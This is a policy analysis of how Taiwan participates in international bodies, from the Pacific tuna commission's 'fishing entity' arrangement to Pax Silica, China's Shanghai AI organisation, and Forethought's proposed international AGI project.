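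Taiwan did not sign the convention. The next day, its representative and the conference's chairman signed a one-page text, WCPFC's *Arrangement for the Participation of Fishing Entities* (2000). In it, the conference "invites" Chinese Taipei to take part as a fishing entity, and Chinese Taipei "declares its intent" to be bound once it has met its own legal requirements. No other government had to sign it alongside Taiwan. New Zealand keeps the original in its treaty archives and sends a certified copy to Taiwan and to each state that signed the convention.

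Taiwan agreed to be bound by "the regime established by the Convention" without becoming a party to the convention. The distinction matters to governments that don't want to make a treaty with Taiwan, but it changes very little for a fishing captain, because an annex requires a fishing entity to comply with the convention's obligations. When the commission refers to its members, it includes the fishing entity as well as the states. The arrangement took effect for Taiwan on 2 November 2004, according to the University of Oregon's treaty database, *MEA Membership actions by Taiwan*.

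Taiwan takes part in the commission's decisions, but it cannot provide the chair or vice-chair because the convention reserves those posts for parties. The commission normally decides by consensus, and must do so when it shares out catches. If it votes on other questions of substance, a proposal needs three-quarters of the votes in each of two groups, one made up of the Pacific countries in a regional fisheries agency and the other of everyone else. Taiwan votes in the second group, as do China, Japan and the United States.

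States in the commission can settle disputes through the procedures of the law of the sea, which include courts designed mainly for states. If a dispute involves a fishing entity and talks fail, either side can send it to final and binding arbitration under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, some of which cover cases where one side is not a state. Taiwan and China could in principle take each other to arbitration this way, but neither has an obvious reason to, since a case would put them on equal terms before a tribunal.

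The commission's 2006 boarding rules let inspectors from a member state check fishing vessels on the high seas. But the rules apply in full between a state and a fishing entity only after the state notifies the commission. Chinese and Taiwanese inspectors therefore don't automatically get the right to board each other's fishing boats.

Taiwan carries out its duties through its own laws and reports. Regulations from its Ministry of Agriculture define the commission's waters for Taiwanese tuna boats. In WCPFC's *Annual Report* (2006), Chinese Taipei described its three tuna fisheries to the commission's scientists. The seafood industry evidently thinks the delegation has influence. In November 2025 Kevin Lin of the conservation group Ocean Outcomes wrote to Taiwanese officials on behalf of a seafood company to ask for stronger tuna measures (Lin (2025), in *WCPFC*).

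The "fishing entity" formula worked well enough for other governments to use it again in the North Pacific. Taipei Times reported in 2013 that Taiwan was the third to sign up to the fisheries commission there, after the United States and Japan, and the only participant to join as a fishing entity.

### The same boats in the Indian Ocean

Taiwan's tuna boats also work in the Indian Ocean, where Taiwan has far fewer rights. The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission is part of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and the commission's rules do not allow a fishing entity to join. Taiwanese specialists attend as invited experts, who can share data and answer questions but cannot vote. Taiwan has no treaty duty to follow the commission's decisions, but it mostly applies them anyway, as it does with the WHO's health rules.

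This is awkward for the commission, because Taiwan has one of the largest longline fleets in that ocean. Longliners trail lines with thousands of hooks, and they catch much of the bigeye tuna there. The boats and the fish are much the same as in the Pacific, so the commission's tie to the UN is the most likely reason Taiwan has a vote in the Pacific but can send only guests to this commission.

The southern bluefin tuna commission's founding treaty was open only to states, but the commission had no such tie. Its members set up an "extended commission" with the same tasks and an equal vote for each participant, and Taiwan joined it in 2002. The commission's website lists Taiwan as "Taiwan, Fishing Entity of". China is not a member, which may be why Taiwan could use its own name.

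International bodies can penalize Taiwan even where it has no vote. Taiwan has been a cooperating participant in the Atlantic tuna commission, which gives it a share of the catch but no vote. In 2005 the members concluded that Taiwanese operators had been disguising where they caught their fish, and cut Taiwan's bigeye quota for 2006 by more than two-thirds. Taipei scrapped a large number of boats.

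The European Union has used access to its market in a similar way. Its rules against illegal fishing cover imports from "flag states", the governments that register the boats, and the European Commission has treated "the fishing entity Taiwan" as one of them. In 2015 the Commission warned that it might ban Taiwanese fish. Taiwan passed stricter laws, and the EU lifted the warning in 2019. Foreign governments could enforce these rules because Taiwanese companies wanted tuna quotas and European customers. Taiwan's power stations had similarly needed American fuel.

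### Why Beijing put up with it

Beijing has rarely explained why it tolerates these arrangements, so the reasons are partly guesswork, but it must have helped that China benefits from both. China would be the obvious target of a Taiwanese bomb, and the inspections protect it and require almost nothing of it. Its own huge fishing fleet would also lose out if Taiwanese boats could ignore catch limits.

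But a shared interest was not enough in other fields. Both sides of the Taiwan Strait have an interest in controlling epidemics, yet Beijing accepts Taiwanese experts at some WHO meetings and keeps Taiwan out of the World Health Assembly. Beijing seems readier to accept Taiwan's practical cooperation than any arrangement that raises its standing. Nuclear safeguards are easy for Beijing to accept because they give Taiwan duties without a seat.

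Timing mattered more in the nuclear case. The parties signed INFCIRC/158 just before Taipei lost its place in the agency. Beijing objected in 1972, but it was not yet a member and did not press the point. By the time it joined, inspectors had been visiting Taiwan for years. An early start did not save Taiwan's seat at ICAO, though.

INFCIRC/158 refers to "the Government of the Republic of China" throughout, so careful wording cannot explain why Beijing accepts it. Beijing would never agree to that language today, but nobody has had to ask it to, because the old text is still in force. A new agreement would reopen the question of the name.

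The Pacific tuna commission is harder to explain, because Taiwan got a vote there. The terms "fishing entity" and "Chinese Taipei" helped, since they let China sit with Taiwan without treating it as a state. It also helped that five of the Pacific island states in the negotiations recognised Taipei at the time, and that Taiwan was taking part before there was a commission to exclude it from. China abstained when the conference adopted the convention, but joined in 2004 because staying out would have left others to divide the catch.

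## Taiwan's place in AI bodies so far

Governments have only recently begun to set up international bodies for artificial intelligence (AI), so there are few cases. The main one is Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It began in December 2025 with seven signatories and had 25 by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. Taiwan attends the coalition's summits but has not signed its founding declaration.

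Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the advanced logic chips that AI systems run on, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). That makes it the coalition's most important chip producer, yet it is not among the signatories, which include El Salvador and Paraguay.

Taiwan also didn't sign the main text of the Pacific tuna commission, but it got a vote and accepted binding duties through a separate text. Pax Silica has neither votes nor binding duties, so its participants differ mainly in whether they may sign and whether they get invited.

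### A guest at the launch

The US State Department held the first Pax Silica summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, chaired it. Reports disagree about who signed the declaration that day. In *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, a note to clients of the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, Heidlage and Kolluru count six signatories and say Israel did not sign. A January report from Focus Taiwan gives eight signatories.

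Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), both name the same seven countries, which are the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Both governments signed and had officials present, so seven is almost certainly right.

Taiwan's role was unclear at first, partly because the State Department published two different lists. A press release from the day before the summit did not list Taiwan as either a participant or a guest. A fact sheet credited Taiwan with "guest contributions", along with the European Union, Canada and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries.

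Helberg denied that Washington had sidelined Taiwan. He told reporters that Taiwan "was at the table" and had joined discussions on manufacturing and semiconductors, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan made 'essential contributions' at Pax Silica summit* (2025). He added that it attended every session where one would expect it to play an important role, which leaves open whether it attended the others.

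### What the signatories agreed to

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and vague, and MDDI calls it non-binding. It relies on verbs such as "affirm", "recognize", "believe" and "encourage". In the firmest passages, the signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to AI technology and intend to "further strengthen economic and national security cooperation". The declaration sets up no secretariat, budget, voting procedure or membership rules. It does not name China, though its passages on dumping, overcapacity and excessive dependence plainly concern it.

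None of this wording excludes Taiwan. The signatories refer to their "peoples", "nations" and "economies", but never to states. A signatory need not be a state either, since the European Commission signed for the whole EU in June 2026 (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). This precedent is of limited use to Taiwan because the EU's member states gave it the power to act for them, and no large country objects when the EU signs something.

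### The joint statement of January 2026

AIT and TECRO, the offices that stand in for embassies, signed a joint statement on Pax Silica on 27 January 2026, according to Hammond-Chambers in *Taiwan and US Announce Moves To Boost Supply Chain Security*, another BowerGroupAsia note. A photograph in Taiwan Today's *Taiwan, US convene economic dialogue in Washington DC* (2026) shows Helberg and Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, watching the signing. The two men were leading a round of the Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue, a series of talks that Washington and Taipei began in 2020.

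In the statement, the two sides "endorse the principles of the Pax Silica Declaration" and agree to deepen their economic cooperation "in close coordination with the Pax Silica signatories". *Lai* (Lin, 2026), a Focus Taiwan report, quotes both phrases and notes that the statement left open whether Taiwan would sign the declaration.

Taiwan has endorsed the principles but is not a signatory. The signatories have not bound themselves to anything, so it is hard to see how Taiwan could breach its endorsement. The endorsement still has some political significance, since Taiwan has said that it favours investment screening, protection for sensitive technology and less dependence on unreliable suppliers. These were already its policies, and President Lai Ching-te talks openly of "non-red" supply chains, meaning ones without China.

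The other half of the bargain is weaker, because only the United States signed with Taiwan. The phrase about close coordination therefore places no expectation on Japan, South Korea or the rest. The January statement gives Taiwan a closer relationship with one participant rather than the place among all participants that its tuna arrangement gave it.

Taiwan was able to use its own name. The statement's title refers to "U.S.-Taiwan" cooperation and doesn't use "Chinese Taipei" or "Taiwan, China". Beijing is not in the coalition, and AIT and TECRO routinely write "Taiwan" in their agreements, so nobody had to negotiate a substitute.

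Washington and Taipei had used similar methods before. When a group of governments issued a declaration on exports of armed drones in October 2016, Taiwan published its own statement of support. The American Institute in Taiwan's *AIT Welcomes Taiwan's Statement of Support for Joint Declaration* praised this as the act of a responsible player in export control. In August 2020 the two offices issued a bilateral declaration on the security of 5G mobile networks "on behalf of their respective authorities", according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Joint Declaration on 5G Security* (2020). For Pax Silica the two sides combined these methods, using a bilateral text to attach Taiwan to a multilateral one.

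### What came with the endorsement

A week later, Lai said the two sides would prepare to set up working groups (Taiwan's Presidential Office, *President Lai holds press conference on Taiwan-US Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue*, 2026). Taiwan's economics ministry listed seven areas of agreement, including drones, critical minerals, undersea cables and joint projects in the Philippines and Latin America. Hammond-Chambers thought the meeting had a full agenda but few results, which seems fair because most of the listed items are things to "explore".

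Some of the work concerns AI itself. Taiwan's deputy digital minister, Isabel Hou, said that the two sides had agreed to promote a trustworthy body of texts in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, for training language models. Most Chinese text online comes from the mainland and uses simplified characters, so a model trained on it may pick up Beijing's vocabulary and views. *MODA Promotes Strategic Alignment for AI Development Amid Deepening Digital Cooperation*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports that more than 200 agencies had contributed over 3,000 datasets, totalling 1.1 billion tokens (short pieces of text). That is useful for adapting an existing model, but developers use trillions of tokens to train one from scratch.

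Taiwan also has reasons to want more than a bilateral channel. Its chipmakers buy their most advanced lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and get nearly all their gallium and germanium from Chinese suppliers. They also need helium, and Qatar, which produces about a third of the world's supply, had to stop production during the war in Iran. The Stimson Center identifies these as weak points in the supply chain. A promise from Washington does little about any of them. The Netherlands and Qatar both belong to the coalition, although signing a non-binding declaration would not have restored Qatar's helium production.

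### Why Taiwan has not signed

Helberg has given several reasons, and they don't fit together very well. In December 2025 he said that Washington had not wanted to duplicate its existing talks with Taipei. But a bilateral channel evidently did not stop Japan from signing the declaration just after it had signed a joint statement with the United States, as Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records.

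At the same briefing, a Taiwanese reporter asked whether Taiwan could become a full participant. Helberg asked for "a little bit of room to let sensitive conversations unfold on a bilateral basis". Later that month he said that Taiwan might sign at some point if both sides agreed on a text that suited it. In January he called the joint statement a "major milestone" but gave no date for Taiwan's entry (Hou, 2026, *Taiwan, U.S. hold sixth Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue*). He never ruled out a signature or said what the sensitive part was.

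Heidlage and Kolluru offer a more specific explanation. Their sources told them that Washington had limited Taiwan's participation at the request of two of the founding members, but they don't name the sources or the two governments. Their note is also wrong about Israel's signature, so it needs some caution.

Still, the story is plausible. None of the seven launch signatories has diplomatic relations with Taipei, and several trade heavily with China. The declaration's stated intention to strengthen "economic and national security cooperation" could have worried them. If Taiwan signed the same declaration, each of them would be announcing closer security cooperation with Taiwan. A separate statement between AIT and TECRO avoids that. That worry would also explain why Helberg thought the text might need work before Taiwan could sign.

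Washington may have had its own doubts. In the week of the launch, President Trump announced that the United States would not block sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, so he was not always trying to provoke Beijing. The declaration gives nobody the power to refuse a new signatory, and the State Department, which was organising the event, could have put Taiwan on the list. If two members did object, Washington chose to accommodate them rather than have Taiwan sign.

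Hammond-Chambers sees the arrangement as deliberate. He thinks Taiwan's status puts it inside the trusted group while avoiding "the political and legal steps of formal accession". The political steps probably were an obstacle, but the legal ones can't have been much of one, since a non-binding declaration with no entry procedure hardly has any. Together, the accounts suggest that other governments' worries about Beijing kept Taiwan from signing, but the evidence for who worried, and how much, comes from one anonymous report.

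### From the June summit to San Francisco

By the second summit, in June 2026, officials had settled on calling Taiwan a "non-signatory participant". Isabel Hou represented it there. Nine signatories joined that week, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). The total had reached 24, according to *美主導矽盛世倡議成員增至24個 聚焦AI供應鏈安全* (2026) from Taiwan's Central News Agency.

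The EU was a guest at the launch on the same terms as Taiwan, and it signed just over six months later. Canada, another of the original guests, had still not signed by November. Since Canada is undoubtedly a state, a missing signature does not by itself mark a participant as less than one, though people will read Taiwan's that way.

The summit also produced a statement on AI opportunity, which commits its signatories to pro-growth policies and investment in AI infrastructure. ITIF counts 35 countries that signed it, but it is not clear whether Taiwan signed.

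So far, signing has brought few benefits that Taiwan clearly lacks. At the June summit Helberg announced PaxPass, a system to check cargo and speed trusted shipments through customs, for which the United States has promised 50 million dollars. Taiwan's chip exporters would have an obvious interest in it, and officials said access to the fast lane depends on whether the shipment is trusted. The State Department also said in March that it intended to put 250 million dollars into the Pax Silica Fund. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published by the small American outlet Bureaucracy Times, found no record of how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

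On 15 November 2026, at what the State Department called a Founders Retreat, ten governments signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. They were the seven from the launch plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and the protection of technology. Taiwan did not sign the new text, and as of early December it had not signed the original declaration either.

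Most signatories of the original declaration, including the EU and Germany, were missing from San Francisco too, so signing was not enough to join the inner group. But the comparison with Qatar and the Emirates is awkward for Taiwan. They signed the declaration in January 2026, the same month Taiwan endorsed its principles, and ten months later they were helping to decide what the coalition would work on. If the five groups start drafting common rules on, say, who may buy advanced chips, Taiwan will want to take part, since its factories would have to follow them. It may well be invited, but it is not entitled to an invitation.

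That makes Taiwan's position more like its old seat at the World Health Assembly than its membership of APEC, because Washington could exclude it without a vote by not inviting it again. Unlike at the Assembly, Beijing has no say over who is invited. Taiwan's place depends instead on the State Department and on how much the coalition needs its chips.

That need could shrink, because the Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40 per cent of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term. The chipmaker TSMC plans six plants in Arizona, but only one was running in early 2026, according to the Stimson Center. So for some years, a coalition on AI supply chains that ignored Taiwan would make little sense.

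Beijing's public complaint about the San Francisco Declaration had little to do with Taiwan. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attacked the ten as an "exclusive small circle" that wanted to shut China out, and did not mention Taiwan. One short commentary is limited evidence, but leaving Taiwan's name off the signature page gives Beijing less to protest about.

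### The organisation in Shanghai

China has its own AI body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish it, making their countries its founding members. These included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the body as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

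Pax Silica rests on a non-binding declaration, while the Shanghai body has a founding agreement, members and a headquarters, so it needs a rule on who may join. The ministry's announcement does not include that rule. It mentions only "countries" as founding members, which leaves open whether a customs territory or an economy could join.

The obstacle to Taiwan's joining is China, which led the organisation's founding and hosts its headquarters in Shanghai. APEC's members could admit Taiwan while China was still an applicant, but China has been in this organisation from the start. Taiwan could probably expect at most a subordinate place like the one it turned down at Interpol in 1984. The organisation's intergovernmental status would not by itself exclude Taiwan, which belongs to the WTO, another intergovernmental body. Resolution 2758 would not exclude it either, because the organisation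 is independent of the UN.

Even under a generous membership rule, Taiwan would face the problem it had in APEC when China hosted. An organisation headquartered in Shanghai would have China as its host every year, and Taiwan's delegates would need Beijing's permission to enter for any meeting there.

Other governments have more choice, at least for now. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation within a few weeks. Washington dislikes this. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reports that in August the State Department had prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement to choose between the American coalition and Beijing's framework. Such pressure could help or hurt Taiwan, because governments that side firmly with Washington have less reason to keep Taiwan at a distance, while those trying to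 stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing have more.

### Safety institutes and the UN panel

Pax Silica deals with supply chains and investment, and its declaration contains little about AI risks. Two other bodies address these risks more directly, but Taiwan has no seat of its own in either.

In November 2024, ten founding members launched an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The founders were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Taiwan was left out even though China was not a member and so could not block it from inside. Six of the ten founders later signed Pax Silica at its launch.

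Taiwan could have contributed to the network, since its digital ministry had opened an AI evaluation centre in 2023, a year before the network began. Members did not have to be states. They were institutes and government offices with a technical job, and the EU took part through its AI Office. Taiwan's absence may come from the same caution that seems to have kept it from signing Pax Silica, or the founders may have invited governments that had already been at the AI summits in Britain and South Korea. There is too little on record to tell which explanation is right.

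The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, made up of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The secretary-general recommends the members and the Assembly appoints them. No government, including Taiwan's, has a seat, but a Taiwanese scientist could in theory serve as an individual, much as Taiwanese doctors attend some WHO meetings.

Nationality still matters, because the rules allow no more than two panel members from the same country. The UN Secretariat treats Taiwan as a province of China, so it would presumably count a Taiwanese expert as one of China's two. China would then have another reason to object, because the appointment would take one of its places. Alongside the panel, the Assembly also set up a yearly dialogue on AI governance. Governments speak for themselves in the dialogue, and Taiwan can't take part because it has no UN seat.

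## Which formula an AI project could borrow

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a joint AI project and deals with Taiwan by name. It ends with a plain-English draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. Intelsat is the organisation that governments set up in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites.

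Forethought describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. But the note names countries and percentages, so readers can work out how the treaty would affect Taiwan.

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Forethought adds the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because they are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan should rank near the top by that test, but Forethought leaves it out to make China more likely to join. China isn't a founder either, because Forethought presumes the United States would not accept it.

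Members would finance the project and need its approval to train very large AI models of their own. Very large companies and other "economic areas" could buy in later, and the draft names China, the European Union and Chinese Taipei among those areas. A footnote suggests that Taiwan might get its shares at a discount in return for providing chip factories.

### Whether Chinese Taipei could vote

Like APEC's "economy" and the WTO's "separate customs territory", the term "economic area" lets Taiwan in without anyone calling it a state. But Forethought's explanation of the proposal gives voting rights only to countries, and seats on the board of governors only to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. It does not specify whether Chinese Taipei counts as a country.

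The treaty text is ambiguous about whether Taiwan would vote. The clause that denies votes mentions companies and individuals but not economic areas, which suggests that Taiwan would vote, but it falls under a heading about members that are "non-countries", which suggests that it might not. The same ambiguity affects the European Union, so it is more likely an oversight than a decision about Taiwan.

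It would be better to settle the membership wording at the start, because a dispute over the names of Taiwan's ministries delayed its entry to the WTO's procurement agreement by six years. The founders could copy the WTO's explanatory note, which extends the word "country" to customs territories and which Beijing accepted when it joined. Or they could give a vote to every member that is not a company or an individual. The second wording is safer because nobody has to apply the word "country" to Taiwan.

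### What 5 per cent would buy

Each participant's votes in the project would be proportional to its share of the ownership. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the eight other founders 15 per cent between them. Forethought reserves another 10 per cent for countries "in good standing", which include non-members that stop training frontier models. Half of that would be split equally among those countries and half in proportion to population, so Taiwan would get roughly 0.04 per cent of the project if nearly every country qualified. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale in stages.

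Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds. These include choosing the company that develops AGI, deploying a model, limiting what values it may have and amending the treaty. The nine founders together hold 67 per cent, a third of a percentage point more than they need. If they all agree, they could pass a major decision even if all the other participants, with a combined 33 per cent, voted against it.

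This example assumes that Taiwan buys 5 per cent and that its vote counts. Forethought doesn't divide the 15 per cent among the eight smaller founders, so the table uses equal shares of just under 1.9 per cent each. It covers a major proposal that needs 66.7 per cent to pass. The United States and Taiwan support the proposal, and every other non-founder opposes it.

| Smaller founders voting against | Votes in favour without Taiwan | Votes in favour with Taiwan |
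|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| One | 65.1% | 70.1% |
| Two | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Three | 61.4% | 66.4% |

Taiwan's vote decides whether a proposal passes only when one or two founders dissent. Regardless of how Taiwan votes, the proposal passes if no founder dissents and fails if three do. Even this overstates Taiwan's influence, because the United States could also seek the missing votes from the other buyers.

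These sums use the full 100 per cent of votes as the total, but Forethought does not specify whether unsold shares count towards it. If they don't, the United States would start with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could make major decisions alone. If Taiwan then bought its 5 per cent before anyone else bought any, it and the United States would together have 57 of 82 votes, or 69.5 per cent, enough to outvote all eight other founders.

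Forethought's explanation of the proposal includes a second test that would prevent this. Two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would also have to agree to a major decision. The treaty text leaves that test out. The smaller founders would surely want it included, and they would be right, though it would also limit what Taiwan could do with its shares.

Intelsat's record suggests that voting shares may matter less than they appear to. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and needed another 12.5 percentage points from its partners for important decisions, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). But the members made most decisions unanimously.

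Founders of the AGI project would also have powers that nobody can buy. They would host all its data centres, half of them in the United States, and their leaders would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. With a 5 per cent stake, Taiwan would own more than twice as much as an average smaller founder but have none of these powers.

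Under Forethought's draft, Taiwan would be hard to keep out. Refusing an applicant that is willing to invest and follow the rules is a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes, and the United States alone holds more than a third. Even if Beijing bought every share on sale, it could not exclude Taiwan without American help. Taiwan's entry would therefore depend mostly on Washington, whereas in the CPTPP any one member can keep it out.

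### The argument for leaving Taiwan out

Forethought gives its reason for leaving Taiwan out in one sentence. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. China's entry would be valuable.
2. Having Taiwan as a founder would deter China from joining.
3. Letting Taiwan join later would not deter China.
4. The project can secure Taiwan's chips without giving Taiwan a founder's seat.

China's entry would be valuable because leaving it out could, Forethought worries, lead to racing or conflict. Forethought also wants the project to have at least a short-term monopoly on developing AGI, so that the developers can slow down at dangerous moments. But the project mainly needs China to stop training rival models, and the draft already offers benefits to countries that do so without joining: access to some of the project's models, part of the profits and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate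 their sovereignty. Membership would add influence over decisions and the ability to buy the most advanced chips, and Washington may not want China to have either. Forethought recounts that Intelsat managed without the Soviet Union, whose rival system stayed small. That is only mildly reassuring, because a rival AI project might do serious harm while it was still small.

A Taiwanese founder would probably deter Beijing from joining the AGI project. Beijing has stayed out of bodies because of Taiwan before, including the Olympic movement for two decades. It has also joined APEC, the WTO and the Pacific tuna commission when Taiwan was already in them or about to enter, but Taiwan did not outrank it in any of them. In the AGI project, a Taiwanese founder would have some control over the shutdown switches, while China would have none because it joined later.

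It is much less clear that leaving Taiwan out would persuade China to join. The United States has a majority in the body, and China could block nothing without a founder's help. China also has its own AI organisation in Shanghai. Suppose, for illustration, that China had a 10 per cent chance of joining without a Taiwanese founder and a 5 per cent chance with one. By leaving Taiwan out, the founders would lose the world's most important chipmaking economy at once, and in 19 cases out of 20 this would not change whether China joined.

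The WTO is the best evidence that China could accept Taiwan joining later, since Beijing agreed to Taiwan's membership there on condition that China entered first. But the delay would have no fixed end. Taiwan has waited five years for the CPTPP to begin talks on its membership. Forethought's formal rule is more favorable to Taiwan, but GATT also required only a two-thirds vote, and its members still let Beijing dictate the order of entry even though China was not a member. Washington might insist on admitting Taiwan, or it might give up Taiwan's entry to get China to join.

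Securing the chips looks like the easiest part. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, earns most of its revenue from American customers. Taiwan depends on the United States for arms and has already endorsed the principles of Pax Silica. But beyond ordinary sales, Forethought wants the project to be first in line for chips, TSMC to expand its production, and suppliers to refuse countries that are not in good standing, potentially including China. If this angered Beijing, Taiwan would be the nearest target.

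Forethought also suggests that allied countries could threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment to persuade the United States to share control of AGI. If the Netherlands can earn a founder's seat that way, Taiwan should be able to as well. The draft lists the ability to buy frontier chips among the benefits of membership, so if Taiwan stayed outside, it would have no assurance of being able to buy chips made in its own factories.

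The argument best supports withholding the founder's title from Taiwan when China might realistically join. It doesn't justify leaving Taiwan's vote uncertain, or making Taiwan wait once China clearly won't join.

### How Taiwan left Intelsat

Intelsat, Forethought's own model, had to deal with the two Chinas. The Republic of China (ROC) ratified Intelsat's permanent agreement on 25 February 1972, four months after the UN gave China's seat to Beijing, according to the United Nations' edition of the agreement. Intelsat was not a UN body, and governments deposited their ratifications with the United States, which still recognised Taipei.

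President Nixon was in China that same week. Temporary ground stations in Beijing and Shanghai sent television coverage of his visit to an Intelsat satellite over the Pacific, according to an anniversary booklet from COMSAT (1978), the American company that managed the system. Beijing was therefore willing to let ground stations on its territory use the network while Taipei was a member, but it did not join Intelsat itself.

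In September 1976 the ROC gave notice that it was withdrawing, and it left on 10 December. Taipei may have wanted to leave before the other members voted it out, but the treaty record contains no reason. China joined on 16 August 1977. It declared that the signatures of "the Chiang clique usurping the name of China" were "illegal and null and void", according to the text in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

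Taiwan had already withdrawn by then, so the declaration could not take anything from it. The declaration also could not erase the record, and when the UN printed the agreement in 1981, the list of ratifications still included the Republic of China, with a footnote about its withdrawal.

Beijing joined Intelsat only after Taipei left, which fits Forethought's worry. But the ROC had signed as China, and Beijing objected to its use of that name. A member called Chinese Taipei would not be claiming China's place. Intelsat shows that two governments could not both represent China in one organisation, but not that Beijing would refuse to sit with Taiwan under another name.

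Taiwan's ground stations went on using Intelsat satellites over the Pacific and Indian Oceans into the 1990s. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), members and non-members paid Intelsat the same rate for the same type of service. Non-members could also take complaints to Intelsat through its board of governors. COMSAT counted about 120 countries, territories and possessions using the system full time at the end of 1977, when Intelsat had just over 100 members. According to the lawyer Wear (1995), Intelsat was by then trying to give non-members more direct access.

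Taiwan lost its vote and its share of the returns on investment. It could not easily return, because under the agreement only states that belonged to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, could invest. Intelsat's satellite business became a private company in 2001. The intergovernmental body that remains has 149 member states, according to ITSO (2025), and Taiwan is not one of them.

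This was tolerable for a telephone system, because a call sounds the same whether or not the caller's government has a vote. Customers of an AGI project would be much more vulnerable, because non-members could use only the models that the project chose to open to them. The members could also declare a country not in good standing by a two-thirds vote, and Forethought proposes cutting such countries out of all AI-related trade. If Taiwan had to stay outside for some time, an equal-price rule like Intelsat's would help it, provided the rule also guaranteed access to the same models.

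### An allied project without China

If the founders don't want China to join, or have given up on its joining, the main argument for excluding Taiwan disappears, but their own caution remains. None of the nine recognises Taiwan, and worries about Beijing's reaction seem to have kept Taiwan from signing the Pax Silica declaration.

The project could avoid this problem by copying Taiwan's arrangement with the Pacific tuna commission. The nine founders would sign the treaty with one another. Taiwan would sign a separate short text with the project itself, accepting the same duties, and the treaty would define "member" to include Taiwan. No founder would then have to sign the same document as Taiwan. With Beijing outside the project, the text could probably use the name "Taiwan", as the American-Taiwanese statement on Pax Silica did.

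Taiwan should have a vote from the first day it takes on duties. The founders could set aside 5 per cent for Taiwan out of the 23 per cent on sale, so none of them would give up any equity. They could also count Taiwan as a tenth founder in two-thirds votes, which would raise the number needed from six to seven.

Sharing secrets with Taiwan would be harder. Chinese intelligence has repeatedly recruited Taiwanese officers and officials, so the other members would have good reason to worry about leaks. But four of the nine founders are also outside the Five Eyes, and the project would need new security rules for them with or without Taiwan.

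The two safeguards that Forethought gives to founders, a piece of a decryption key and a shutdown switch, carry quite different risks. Cryptographers can split a key so that any seven of ten pieces rebuild it and six reveal nothing. A thief who stole Taiwan's piece, or an army that seized it, would still need six more. A stolen or seized shutdown switch is more dangerous, because whoever controls it may be able to stop the data centres alone. Taiwan could therefore safely hold a piece of the key, but it should have a switch only if several members must agree to its use.

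The treaty also has to cover the possibility that Beijing takes control of Taiwan. The project could give Taiwan's seat to the authorities that autonomously control its chip industry and AI policy, much as the WTO requires autonomy over trade. If those authorities lost that autonomy, Taiwan's rights would stop, so Beijing would not inherit them as it inherited China's seat at the UN.

Otherwise, the same rules on withdrawal and expulsion should apply to Taiwan as to everyone else. That would make its place in the project safer than its seat at the World Health Assembly, which lapsed when nobody renewed the invitation. Taiwan's place would still depend heavily on Washington. The founders can amend the treaty with 67 per cent of the votes, so an American president who wanted a bargain with Beijing could remove Taiwan if the other founders agreed.

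### A project that hopes to admit China

A project that is serious about including China would do better to use the WTO's formula. Taiwan would join as Chinese Taipei, in a membership category also open to others, and would sign the same accession document as any other late entrant. Beijing has accepted both the name and this kind of category before.

The founders would need to set the timing of entry before they open talks with either side. As in the WTO, the project could promise Beijing that China would enter first, and that both would be approved at one meeting, so that China would have no vote on Taiwan's entry. It should also set a deadline, so that if China has not joined within, say, two years, Taiwan enters without it. Otherwise Beijing could keep Taiwan out by never finishing its own negotiations.

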